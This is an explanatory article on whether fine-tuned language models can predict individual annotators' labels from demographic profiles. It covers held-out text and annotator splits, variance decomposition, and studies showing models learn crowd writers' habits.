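# Can fine-tuned language models predict new annotators from demographics alone? Testing on held-out texts and held-out people

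## Predicting how one person will label a text

Many language datasets consist of texts and the labels people gave them, such as "offensive" for a comment, "polite" for an email or "unsafe" for a chatbot's answer. A person who labels texts is an annotator, and the label one annotator gives one text is an annotation. Annotators often disagree, especially on questions of taste and offence where no answer is correct for everybody. Researchers have therefore trained language models to predict each person's label separately, sometimes from only the text and a few demographic facts about the annotator. If such a model worked for people who have never labelled anything, it could be used in their place.

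### Eight people and one comment

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment whose writer swears, calls the news both funny and sad, and wishes that old men in politics would stop telling women what to do with their bodies. Eight annotators rated the comment from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). The four men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the four women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5.

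Datasets usually keep one label per text, most often by majority vote. Here the most common rating is 3, with three votes, so the dataset would record a 3 although five of the eight people chose something else. Averaging also hides differences, since the men and the women both have a mean of 2.5 even though the men's ratings are in the middle of the scale and the women's reach both ends.

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements* that majority voting can make a dataset contradict itself even if every annotator was perfectly consistent. Suppose two sentences contain the same phrase but are labeled by different people. If most of the first group find the phrase offensive and most of the second group do not, the sentences get opposite labels, and a model trained on them has to treat the contradiction as noise. Voting can also hide the opinions of the people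 a text is about. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue that the group targeted by hate speech may be a small fraction of the annotators, and so may be outvoted on whether a statement harms them.

### A mostly empty table

The data before any voting form a table with a row for each text and a column for each annotator. An invented miniature:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
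| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | 2 | | 5 | |
| Text B | | 1 | | 1 |
| Text C | 3 | | | 4 |
| Text D | | | 2 | |

Real tables are much emptier. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced the dataset that contains the Reddit comment above. Its 262 annotators, a sample matched to the US population by sex, age and race, each rated 50 of 1,500 comments. The resulting table has 13,036 ratings in 393,000 cells, so about 3% of the cells are filled and a typical comment has eight or nine ratings. Full tables exist but are small. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes 350 chatbot conversations that every annotator rated for safety. Removing unreliable annotators left 104, which gives 36,400 filled cells.

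Each column belongs to one person, and a dataset can describe that person with an annotator ID or a demographic profile. An annotator ID is an arbitrary number (or, in some models, a learned vector) that stands for one annotator and gives no other information about them. A demographic profile is the annotator's combination of attributes, such as Black, female, aged 35 to 39 and college-educated.

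Profiles might help, since average ratings differ between some groups. Pei and Jurgens found that, compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators rated the same comments 0.18 points more offensive and White annotators rated them 0.10 points less offensive. People over 60 gave higher ratings than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly. These are averages over many people, though, and the gap of about 0.3 points between Black and White annotators is small compared with the four-point gap between two of the women in the opening example.

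### Three things a model could predict

In individual prediction, the model gets text i and some information about annotator j, and predicts y<sub>ij</sub>, the label that annotator j gives to text i. In majority prediction, the model predicts the label that annotators most often give to text i. In distributional prediction, it predicts what share of annotators, or of annotators in some group, would choose each label for text i.

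A model that predicts majority labels well may still predict one person's labels poorly. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, trained one model on majority labels and scored it against individual annotations. On hate speech, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a model with a separate output for each annotator.

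The difference between predicting individual labels and predicting their distribution is clearest in a competition that Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues organised with a separate task for each (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). One item asks how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is in meaning to "Have you ever seen an alien?", on a scale from −5 to 5. The four annotators answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. A perfect answer to the distributional task gives each of those scores a probability of one quarter. For the individual task, the model must also predict which annotator gave which score. Individual predictions can be combined into a distribution, as at least two of the competing teams did, but a distribution alone doesn't show which person gave each label.

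Group averages are easier still to predict. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked language models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. One such estimate came about as close to the true percentage as the average of three to five women's labels, because a handful of people is a noisy sample of a group. This accuracy does not carry over to individuals. Predicting the correct mean of 2.5 for each of the Reddit comment's eight annotators would be off by half a point for every man and by an average of 1.5 points for the women.

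Annotators who are outvoted tend to be harder to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, using past annotations and no demographics. The more an annotator disagreed with others, the larger the error in predicting that person's labels. The number of texts the person had labelled made no significant difference.

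### From prompting to fine-tuning

The simplest way to predict an individual's label with a large language model is zero-shot demographic prompting, in which the model receives the text, a question and a description of a person or group, but no examples of anybody's labels. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) used questions such as "How offensive does a White person think the following text is?" Other researchers address the model as the annotator ("You are…") and have it pick one of several lettered answers.

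Telling a model the annotator's demographic group has not reliably improved its predictions. Sun and colleagues tried nine models and found that naming a group sometimes reduced the error and sometimes increased it. Naming Black annotators improved GPT-3.5's predictions of their offensiveness ratings, made no difference to GPT-4's, and made both models' predictions of politeness ratings worse. Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 newer models with downloadable weights and 4 to 70 billion parameters. Among those trained to follow instructions, adding a profile changed little on average, but it moved predictions towards White annotators' ratings and away from Black annotators'. Larger models were no easier to steer with a profile. On the Reddit comment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without a profile put just over half its probability on a 4, which none of the eight people chose. Told to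 answer as a woman, it put 84% on a 1 and essentially no probability on a 5. Two of the four women gave a 1, and another gave a 5.

One explanation is that the model has never seen how such people label such texts. Fine-tuning supplies those examples by taking a model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on annotations. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion parameters, on ratings of intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment.

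The first is the prediction head. A language model normally ends in a layer that scores every possible next word. Orlikowski and colleagues replaced this layer with a smaller one that gives each label a score, so a five-point scale has five scores. The label with the highest score is the prediction. Reward models, which developers use to train chatbots on human preferences, are built the same way.

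The second is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which makes it affordable to train a model of this size. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a large matrix of weights W. Instead of changing W, LoRA freezes it and adds the product of two thin matrices:

h = Wx + BAx

If W has k rows and d columns, then A has r rows and d columns, and B has k rows and r columns, where r is a small number called the rank. Only A and B change in training. Orlikowski and colleagues used r = 8. For a W of 4,096 by 4,096, that means training 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million that full fine-tuning would train. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from the exact pretrained model, and that BA can be added to W after training, so running the model takes no extra computation. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reports accuracy equal to or better than full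 fine-tuning on several models. Orlikowski and colleagues applied LoRA to the inner layers and trained the prediction head and the word embeddings in full.

### The same text in four formats

Each annotation becomes one training example, so a comment with eight ratings appears eight times. What the model can learn from those eight depends on what stands next to the text. Orlikowski and colleagues compared four formats, shown here for an invented comment and annotator:

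| Format | What the model reads |
| --- | --- |
| Text only | Nice parking, genius. |
| With attributes | Annotator: white, 30 to 34 years old, a man, a college degree<br>Text: Nice parking, genius. |
| With ID | Annotator: unique identifier 118<br>Text: Nice parking, genius. |
| With both | Annotator: unique identifier 118, white, 30 to 34 years old, a man, a college degree<br>Text: Nice parking, genius. |

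The first format is the text-only baseline, and demographics help only if adding them beats it. For the Reddit comment, the eight text-only inputs are identical, so the model must give all eight people the same label and can be right about three of them at most. If the input also includes each annotator's gender, the model can be right about at most four, by predicting 2 (or 3) for the men and 1 for the women. An ID lets the model distinguish all eight, but only because it has been trained on other labels by the same people, so an ID doesn't help predict a new annotator's labels.

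Studies word the annotator's profile differently. Fleisig and colleagues wrote it as a full sentence, beginning, for example, "The reader is a 55-64 year old white female", because they hoped to use associations the model had learned in pretraining.

### Scoring the predictions

Some ratings are often much rarer than others, so a model can score high accuracy while ignoring the rare ones. Orlikowski and colleagues therefore report macro-F1. A label's F1 is twice the number of correct predictions of that label, divided by the sum of the number of times the model predicted it and the number of times it occurs. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

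Take 100 invented annotations with three labels. Model A always answers "not offensive". Model B tries to tell the labels apart.

| Label | Occurs | A: predicted / correct | A: F1 | B: predicted / correct | B: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not offensive | 80 | 100 / 80 | 0.89 | 72 / 66 | 0.87 |
| Somewhat offensive | 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 25 / 9 | 0.45 |
| Very offensive | 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 3 / 3 | 0.75 |
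| Accuracy | | 80% | | 78% | |
| Macro-F1 | | | 0.30 | | 0.69 |

A scores slightly higher on accuracy, but B scores far higher on macro-F1. On the offensiveness data, the text-only model of Orlikowski and colleagues behaved somewhat like A. It learned to predict only the most common rating well, and its macro-F1 fell slightly below that of zero-shot prompting. Part of any gain over such a baseline may come from predicting the rare ratings at all. Macro-F1 also ignores the distance between ratings, so predicting 5 when the true rating is 1 counts as the same error as predicting 2.

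### Why anyone wants simulated annotators

A simulated annotator is a model's output used in place of the label a person would have given. Saving money is a weak reason to simulate ordinary adults. Pei and Jurgens paid $12 an hour, and the median annotator took 13 minutes to label 50 comments, so wages for their whole offensiveness dataset would have come to roughly $700. Experts cost far more. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes expert ratings of AI systems as costly and hard to scale, and proposes that a model rate every output while people rate a subsample.

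A stronger motive for simulating annotators is to cover small or hard-to-reach groups. Amin and colleagues note that recruiting annotators from these groups is slow and sometimes impossible, so simulation is most needed there. But they also expect models to do worst on these groups, because the training data contain little about them or mostly stereotypes.

Models also already judge other models' answers in evaluations of AI systems. With no profile, all the models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested came closest to the ratings of college-educated annotators, and nearly all were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones. A panel of simulated annotators with varied profiles would be an attractive way to correct this skew if the profiles worked.

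Filling gaps in coverage means predicting the labels of people who are absent from the training data. Their IDs are useless to the model, so it has only the text and their demographic profile. To predict their labels better than it could from the text alone, a model fine-tuned on other people's labels must have learned enough about how age, gender, race and education relate to ratings. Testing whether it has requires holding out people, because a test on new texts labeled by the same annotators doesn't measure how well the model predicts new people.

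## Holding out texts, people or both

Every label comes from a pair, one text and one annotator, and either of them can be missing from the training data. A text is known if the training data contain anybody's label for it, and new if they don't. An annotator is known if the training data contain any of that person's labels. This gives four cases, and each of the usual ways to split a dataset tests one of them:

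| | Known annotator | New annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known text | Random annotation split | Annotator split |
| New text | Instance split | Fully disjoint split |

The annotator split is in the top row because its test texts usually occur in training too, although its definition leaves that open.

The invented miniature table of four texts and four annotators had seven labels: A1, A3, B2, B4, C1, C4 and D3, where C4 stands for annotator 4's label for text C. Here is one way to make each split:

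| Split | Test labels | Training labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random annotation | C4 | A1, A3, B2, B4, C1, D3 |
| Instance | C1, C4 | A1, A3, B2, B4, D3 |
| Annotator | B4, C4 | A1, A3, B2, C1, D3 |
| Fully disjoint | B4, C4 | A1, A3, D3 |

Under the annotator split, the model is not trained on any of annotator 4's labels, but it is still trained on texts B and C with other people's labels (B2 and C1). The fully disjoint split also drops those two labels, which leaves only three of the seven for training.

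Real datasets would lose even more. Orlikowski and colleagues held out 53 of the 262 annotators in the offensiveness data, and those 53 people had rated 1,274 of the 1,500 comments. Removing these comments from training would have left 226 at most. In the safety data every annotator rated every conversation, so nothing would have remained. Researchers can instead choose some texts and some people to hold out in advance, test only on labels where both the text and the person are held out, and discard those where only one is. In a full table, holding out a fifth of the texts and a fifth of the people leaves 64% of the labels for training and 4% for testing, and discards the other 32%.

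A random annotation split uses every annotation, but nearly all of its test labels come from texts and annotators that also appear in the training set. If a comment has eight ratings and a random fifth of all ratings go into the test set, the chance that a tested comment has no ratings in the training set is about 1 in 78,000.

### Matching the split to the use

Which split is appropriate depends on what somebody wants to do with the model.

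| Split | What it measures | A matching use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random annotation | Accuracy for known people on texts that others have labelled | Filling in the labels that a dataset's own annotators never gave |
| Instance | Accuracy for known people on new texts | Predicting how a standing panel of experts would label next month's texts |
| Annotator | Accuracy for new people, usually on texts that others have labelled | Adding simulated annotators to a dataset with only a few labels per text |
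| Fully disjoint | Accuracy for new people on new texts | Simulating a stranger's reaction to a text that nobody has labelled |
| Population hold-out | Accuracy for people from a group or country with no annotators in training | Simulating a country that the dataset leaves out |

Filling in missing labels is a large task, since the offensiveness table has about 380,000 empty cells. Testing on a random split of annotations estimates how well a model would fill them, but provides very little evidence of how well it would predict annotators outside the table.

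Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *PERSEVAL*, object to testing on new texts with a fixed set of annotators because, in practice, the people who label the training data are different from those who use the finished system. Their evaluation framework therefore separates training annotators from test users by default. The standard version also keeps the test texts out of training, because the researchers worry that training on a text could affect later predictions for it in unpredictable ways. An extended version allows the test texts into training with other people's labels, to see whether a model can learn from how people disagree about the same text. Their objection is right for a product with a stream of new users, but it has less force for a standing panel, whose members stay the same.

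The framework relaxes the separation between annotators and users for adaptation, in which the model gets a few labels from each test user, either in the training data or after training. Lo and colleagues consider adaptation indispensable where a dataset records no demographics, since the model would otherwise have no information about a new user. An adapted model is somewhere between the two columns of the grid, because it has had some labels from the person, but only a few.

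Holding out a whole population doesn't fit into the grid. In an ordinary annotator split, the test annotators come from the same recruitment pool as the training annotators, and other members of their groups usually remain in training. Orlikowski and colleagues assume that all possible attribute values are known in advance, so they don't test what happens when, say, an entire age group is missing. When a whole population is missing, the model has no labels that show how that population differs from others, whether the texts are known or new. It has to rely on associations from pretraining or on the population's resemblance to groups it has seen. If the texts are known, the model has learned average labels for them, but only from people outside that population.

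### What a label is made of

A simple model shows why the choice of split matters so much. It treats annotator j's label for text i as a sum of five parts:

y<sub>ij</sub> = m<sub>i</sub> + g<sub>j</sub> + p<sub>j</sub> + q<sub>ij</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

The table describes the parts and applies them to one invented rating of a comment. The last column gives invented shares of the variance around the text means, which measures how much people differ when they label the same text.

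| Part | Meaning | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text mean, m<sub>i</sub> | The average label that everybody would give text i | 2.5 | |
| Group effect, g<sub>j</sub> | How far people with j's demographic profile are above or below average on all texts | +0.2 | 5% |
| Person effect, p<sub>j</sub> | How far j is above or below others with the same profile on all texts | +0.5 | 25% |
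| Person-by-text effect, q<sub>ij</sub> | j's particular reaction to text i | +1.1 | 40% |
| Noise, e<sub>ij</sub> | What would change if j labelled the text again on another day | −0.3 | 30% |
| Label, y<sub>ij</sub> | | 4.0 | 100% |

So this annotator belongs to a group that rates slightly high, and she is stricter than most of that group. She also minds this comment more than her general strictness would suggest, perhaps because of its subject. The equation is a simplification, since real ratings are whole numbers. It also assumes that the parts are independent, so their variances add up. If each person labels each text only once, the data can't separate person-by-text effects from noise. The real shares of variance have to be estimated for each dataset.

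### What an ID or a profile can explain

If a text-only model has learned every text mean exactly, its remaining errors come from the other four parts. Information about the annotator could reduce the variance of these parts, which totals 100%. Person-by-text effects are set aside for now.

For a known annotator, an ID can explain up to 30%. The model can use the person's other labels to learn how far above or below the text means they usually rate. That distance is the group effect plus the person effect (5% + 25%), and the model can't separate the two but doesn't need to. The estimate improves with more labels. If the model simply averages n labels, person-by-text effects and noise reduce the explained share by 70/n percentage points. An annotator in the offensiveness data has about 35 training labels under the instance split, so the reduction would be 2 points, leaving 28%.

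For a new annotator, an ID explains 0%.

What attributes can explain for a known annotator depends on how many others have the same profile. If the profile is unique, it works exactly like an ID, and the model can again explain up to 30%. If k training annotators share the profile, the model can't tell them apart and learns their average instead, which explains

5 + 25/k percent

of the variance for those k people. That is 17.5% for two people, 7.5% for ten and 5.5% for fifty. With a widely shared profile, little more than the group effect remains.

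For a new annotator, attributes explain at most 5%, since the person effects the model has learned belong to other people. Using attributes can even make predictions worse. If the model applies the unadjusted average of k training annotators to a new person with the same profile, it explains 5 − 25/k percent. The gain is zero with five such annotators and −20% with one, because in that case the model applies one person's individual tendencies to someone else. A model that gives less weight to averages from small groups can avoid this loss, but then it gains very little from them.

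| Information | Known annotator | New annotator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ID | up to 30% | 0% |
| Attributes, unique profile | up to 30% | at most 5% |
| Attributes, widely shared profile | about 5% | at most 5% |

These percentages overstate the improvement a user would notice. If the labels for a text have a standard deviation of one rating point, explaining 5% of the variance reduces the typical error from 1 point to 0.97, and explaining 30% reduces it to 0.84.

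Adapting to a new person with even one label would help more than knowing their complete demographic profile. Suppose the person rates one text a point above its mean. In this example, 30% of such a deviation persists from text to text on average, so the best guess is that the person will rate other texts 0.3 points above those texts' means. This prediction explains 9% of the variance (30% of 30%), more than the 5% that demographic attributes could explain. Five labels would explain about 20%.

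Person-by-text effects could raise these limits. If annotator 118 is harsh only about jokes on religion, a model with IDs may learn this from the annotator's ratings of other jokes on religion and explain more than 30%. Groups may also share some of these reactions. If women generally minded insults to women more than men did, attributes could explain more than 5% for new annotators, even if women and men had the same average rating over all texts. So the 5% limit holds only for group effects that are the same on every text.

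Researchers in other fields have had the same problem. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, imagine two healthy people who always walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two Parkinson's patients who always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person contributes ten recordings and the test recordings are chosen at random, an algorithm can diagnose everyone perfectly by recognising their speed, but it would be right only about half the time on new people. Among the published studies they reviewed, the median error was 5.6% when the same people could appear in training and test data, and 13.0% when they couldn't. In biology, Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, examined methods that predict whether two proteins interact. In random splits, both proteins were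 already in the training data for over 99% of test pairs, compared with 19% of all possible human protein pairs. Methods tended to do much better on proteins that were in the training data. Park and Marcotte recommended a separate score for each combination of known and new, which means four scores for pairs of proteins and drugs, and would also mean four for texts and annotators. In psychology, researchers had long treated their participants as a sample from a larger population, and Herbert Clark argued in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973) that they should do the same with words. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarise his argument that linguistic materials have idiosyncrasies just as people do, so a finding from one set of words may not generalise to others.

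### Stricter about people, easier on texts

The annotator split is stricter than the instance split in one respect, because a model can't use an ID or a unique profile to identify a person whose labels were not in its training data. If attributes still improve its predictions, they must reflect patterns that different people share.

Overall, though, the annotator split can be the easier test. In Orlikowski and colleagues' annotator split, the training data included every test text for offensiveness, politeness and safety, and at least 99% of the test texts for intimacy and sentiment. Each text had an average of about three training labels for sentiment, six for offensiveness and 86 for safety. With 86 labels for a conversation, a model can learn the average rating almost exactly without learning what makes the conversation unsafe. Under the instance split, it has to estimate that average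 from the wording.

To see how much this can matter, give up the assumption that the model knows every text mean. Suppose instead that each known text has five training labels. Their average misses the true mean with an error variance of 100/5 = 20, on the scale where the variance around text means is 100. For a new text, suppose the error variance is 50. Adding this to the variance that the model can't explain gives the mean squared error of each model, where lower is better:

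| Split | Text only | With attributes | With ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random annotation | 120 | 90 to 115 | 90 |
| Instance | 150 | 120 to 145 | 120 |
| Annotator | 120 | 115 at best | 120 |
| Fully disjoint | 150 | 145 at best | 150 |

For known annotators, the two numbers under "With attributes" are for unique and widely shared profiles.

The text-only model scores 120 under the annotator split, although it has no information about the people in the test. The model with IDs also scores 120 under the instance split, where its training data covers every annotator well. The text-only model's score benefits from texts it saw in training, so the equal scores don't show that new people are as easy to predict as familiar ones.

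The gain over the text-only baseline under the same split measures what information about the annotator adds, because subtracting the baseline removes the difficulty of the texts, which both models share. For IDs, the gain is 30 in both rows with known annotators and zero in both rows with new ones, however hard the texts are. For attributes, it is between 5 and 30 with known annotators and at most 5 with new ones. A lower raw score under the fully disjoint split than under the annotator split may reflect harder texts rather than less useful demographics.

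Macro-F1 makes such gains harder to interpret because it counts exact matches and doesn't add up the way variances do. Suppose a model estimates a rating of 2.4 for a text and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding 0.2 points for the annotator's group changes the prediction from 2 to 3, but if the estimate were 3.0, the prediction would stay at 3. A real but small group effect can therefore leave macro-F1 almost unchanged, and the same effect can produce different gains on different texts.

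Demographics are also more likely to improve predictions when the texts are known. If the training data contain ratings of a comment by several women and several men, the model can learn how the two groups differ on that comment and apply this to a new woman. Under a fully disjoint split, it would have to learn from other comments what kind of text divides the groups. A lack of improvement from demographics is therefore stronger evidence against them when only the annotators are new than when the texts are new too. That evidence is stronger for the safety conversations, which have 86 training labels each, than for the tweets, which have three.

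Researchers disagree about whether holding out people gives a fair estimate. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies* (2017), Little, Varoquaux and colleagues debate the paper by Saeb and colleagues. Little objects that people may differ so much that holding some out removes patterns the algorithm needs, so the test would underestimate what it could learn. Varoquaux partly agrees, but argues that when the application is clear, the intended use should decide the split. He gives the example of holding out whole sites to test whether a diagnosis from brain scans carries over to other sites.

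Little's objection matters for annotators because attributes may fail to improve predictions only because the training data contained too few people. In an experiment on recognising activities from smartphone sensors, Saeb and colleagues found an error of 27% on new people when the algorithm had trained on one person, and about 7% when it had trained on 29. When the same people were in the training and test data, the error was about 2% however many there were. Comparison with a text-only baseline doesn't show whether there were too few people, because the baseline needs only the mean rating of each text, while a model with attributes needs several people per profile, or at least per attribute. A model that fails with the 183 training annotators in the offensiveness data might still succeed with thousands.

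Little also warns that holding out people leaves other confounds in place. If all the healthy people in a medical dataset were younger than the patients, an algorithm could rely on signs of age and still diagnose held-out people accurately. A similar problem would arise if most of a dataset's older annotators came from one recruitment website whose users rate harshly. Age would then improve predictions for new annotators recruited the same way, but the improvement would disappear for older people recruited elsewhere.

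Comparing the gain from attributes under the instance and annotator splits helps explain its source. If attributes help about equally with known and new annotators, the model has probably learned a group pattern. If they help only with known annotators, the model has probably used the profiles as IDs. In that case, most of the gain should come from annotators with unique profiles, which researchers can check by scoring those annotators separately.

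## Question writers missing from the training data

In an early recommendation of this kind in language processing, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, advised that nobody who contributes to a training set should also contribute to the test set. Their annotators wrote the questions and sentences themselves, whereas those in the datasets of Orlikowski and colleagues only rated existing texts.

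### A few people write most of the examples

Many datasets for testing language understanding are written by crowd workers, who are paid to invent questions or sentences. Researchers often choose a small group of good workers and have each write hundreds or thousands of examples. Geva and colleagues suspected that models were learning these workers' habits along with the task.

Suppose a worker starts every contradiction with "Nobody", including the one written for "A man is playing a guitar on stage". A model trained on enough of this worker's sentences can answer "contradiction" whenever a sentence starts with "Nobody", without comparing it with the original. This shortcut fails on sentences by another worker who prefers to change the instrument.

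The study used three datasets that record who wrote each example:

| Dataset | What the writers did | Examples | Writers | Share by the top writer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | Wrote a sentence that follows from a given sentence, contradicts it or does neither | 402,517 | 380 | 10% |
| OpenBookQA | Wrote a multiple-choice question based on a given scientific fact | 5,457 | 84 | 24% |
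| CommonsenseQA | Wrote a multiple-choice question connecting two given concepts | 11,096 | 132 | 17% |

Geva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model from 2018 that is very small by current standards, in the same way for every experiment.

### Recognising the writer

They first put the writer's ID in front of each example. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The gains on OpenBookQA and MNLI were statistically significant, but the CommonsenseQA gain could easily be chance (p = 0.12).

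The right answer to a science question doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a writer's ID should help only if writers have habits that correlate with the answers. The gain from adding the ID may understate how much information about the writer improves predictions, since the model might already be able to identify some writers from their wording.

Geva and colleagues tested whether BERT could identify the writer of each example by training it to choose among the five most productive writers and "other". On CommonsenseQA, the F1 scores for the five writers were between 0.76 and 0.91. The F1 score for the top OpenBookQA writer was 0.8. On MNLI, all five scores were below 0.5.

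The third experiment held writers out. In one version, the test set consisted of everything by one of the five most productive writers. In another, it consisted of everything by five people who had each written little. For comparison, the researchers also made random splits with test sets of the same size, so a smaller training set can't explain the differences in accuracy:

| Dataset | One productive writer held out | Five minor writers held out |
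| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | −13.5 to +8.2 points | −23.3 to −12.4 points |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Each range covers five test sets. The 23-point drop comes from the smallest OpenBookQA set, which has about 44 questions, so each question is worth more than two points. The pattern is more convincing than that one number, because accuracy fell by at least 12 points for all five groups of minor writers. On CommonsenseQA, the results for such groups varied so much between training runs that most of the differences mean little. The MNLI test sets have thousands of examples, so the mix of small gains and losses there is probably real.

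### Unfamiliar writers or hard questions

A model may do badly on a held-out writer because it hasn't learned that person's habits, or because that person writes hard questions. Holding the writer out can't distinguish these explanations, so Geva and colleagues added a control:

1. Hold out all the examples by one productive writer, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out examples.
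2. Move a random 10% of that writer's examples into the training set.
3. Remove the same number of other examples from the training set, so that its size stays the same.
4. Train again and measure accuracy on the writer's remaining examples.
5. Repeat with 20% and 30%.

If the questions are simply hard, a few more of them in training should make little difference. If the model was unfamiliar with the writer, accuracy should rise quickly. Without step 3, a rise might come from having more training data. The invented numbers below show how the control separates three writers when accuracy under a random split is 55%:

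| Writer | Held out completely | After moving 20% into training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard questions, no distinctive habits | 45% | 46% |
| Average questions, distinctive habits | 45% | 60% |
| Easy questions, distinctive habits | 60% | 75% |

The model does equally badly on the first two writers until it is trained on some of their questions. The third writer's habits matter just as much, even though the model does better on this writer than under the random split.

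On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all of the top five writers. These included the two most productive CommonsenseQA writers, for whom the model had already scored 4 and 8 points above the random split without seeing any of their questions. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, although 10% of the top writer's work is almost 4,000 examples. Geva and colleagues concluded that the MNLI differences came mostly from how difficult the examples were. They suggest that the dataset's size and its more even spread of work among writers make models less dependent on any one writer.

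The control covers only people who wrote many questions, but the largest drops were for people who wrote few. It also can't separate the effect of a writer's style from the effect of the writer's subjects. If somebody wrote several questions about magnets, moving one into training may help with the others because they involve similar physics.

A later study, *What Gives the Answer Away?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), shows how misleading held-out scores can be without such a control. The researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions about television clips without showing it the clips. Random guessing would give 20%, so any accuracy above that comes from clues in the questions and answers. Accuracy was 50.6% when the same ten writers contributed to both training and test data. The researchers also trained on nine writers and tested on the tenth, leaving out each writer in turn.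 Accuracy fell for nine of the ten, by up to 21 points, and rose by 23 points for the other. They took the general fall as evidence that models learn writers' habits.

But they had also trained models on one writer's questions at a time and tested them on other questions by the same person. For four of the writers, the two results can be compared:

| Writer | Trained on the same writer | Trained on the nine others |
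| --- | --- | --- |
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% |

The study's two largest drops in accuracy were for w24 and w313, but training on their own questions hardly helped or even hurt. Their questions were hard to guess. Training on a writer's own questions seems to have mattered much more for w118, the one writer for whom accuracy rose, and for w14, where it fell by less than 2 points. The comparison is rough because the models in the two columns were trained on different amounts of data.

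### Did dataset builders follow the advice?

In *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*, Lin, Tafjord and colleagues (2019) first split their reading test, ROPES, by the situations that the questions describe. Models scored high, which the researchers attributed to the habits of writers who had contributed many questions. They then used different writers for the training and test questions, and models had difficulty with the new writers' questions.

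However, only eleven people wrote the questions: seven for training, two for the development set (which researchers use to tune a model) and two for the test set. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs*, found that the answer was a noun phrase for 84% of training questions and 85% of development questions, but only 47% of test questions. Their model beat the baseline by 8.1 points on the development set and by 2.4 on the test set. The development writers were also new to the model, so newness alone can't explain the smaller gain on the test set. The two test writers happened to ask a different kind of question, and a test set written by so few people mostly measures how well a model handles those people's questions.

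Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, kept some writers only for the test set and compared results on their examples with results on the whole test set. They call the differences negligible and conclude that their models don't rely too much on writing style. That seems too generous, because RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT, scored 53.7% on the whole test set and 49.7% on the exclusive writers' examples. The whole set includes those examples, so the gap between familiar and new writers must be larger than 4 points. The data were collected in three rounds, and adding the third round to training raised BERT's accuracy by 5.9 points on the whole test set but by only 3.1 on the exclusive writers. Familiarity with the writers seems to explain this difference, although the two sets may also contain different mixtures of the three rounds.

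Geva again split a question-answering dataset by writer in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), with 23 writers for training and 6 for testing. A more convincing test needs many more writers. In *CREAK*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had 531 people write true and false claims for training and another 153 write the development and test claims. Nobody could write more than 7% of any set. The training and test claims were also about different people and things, so a model couldn't rely on familiar subjects either.

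Other researchers had more pressing data leaks to fix, or kept the same writers for training and test data. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) used separate groups of workers to turn existing training and test questions into claims. After learning that the original question sets overlapped, they split the data by Wikipedia page instead. They had told workers to keep as much of the original wording as possible, which leaves less room for personal style. In *INFOTABS* (2020), a dataset of sentences about tables, people who wrote training examples also wrote nearly all the development and test examples.

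Researchers still keep each writer in a single split when working with texts that people wrote for their own purposes. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) describes a benchmark for predicting whether posts are helpful, with no user in more than one split. The leak from sharing writers across splits can be small in such data. In *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026), F1 for detecting anxiety was 89.3% on new authors and about 0.7 points higher when authors could appear in both training and test data.

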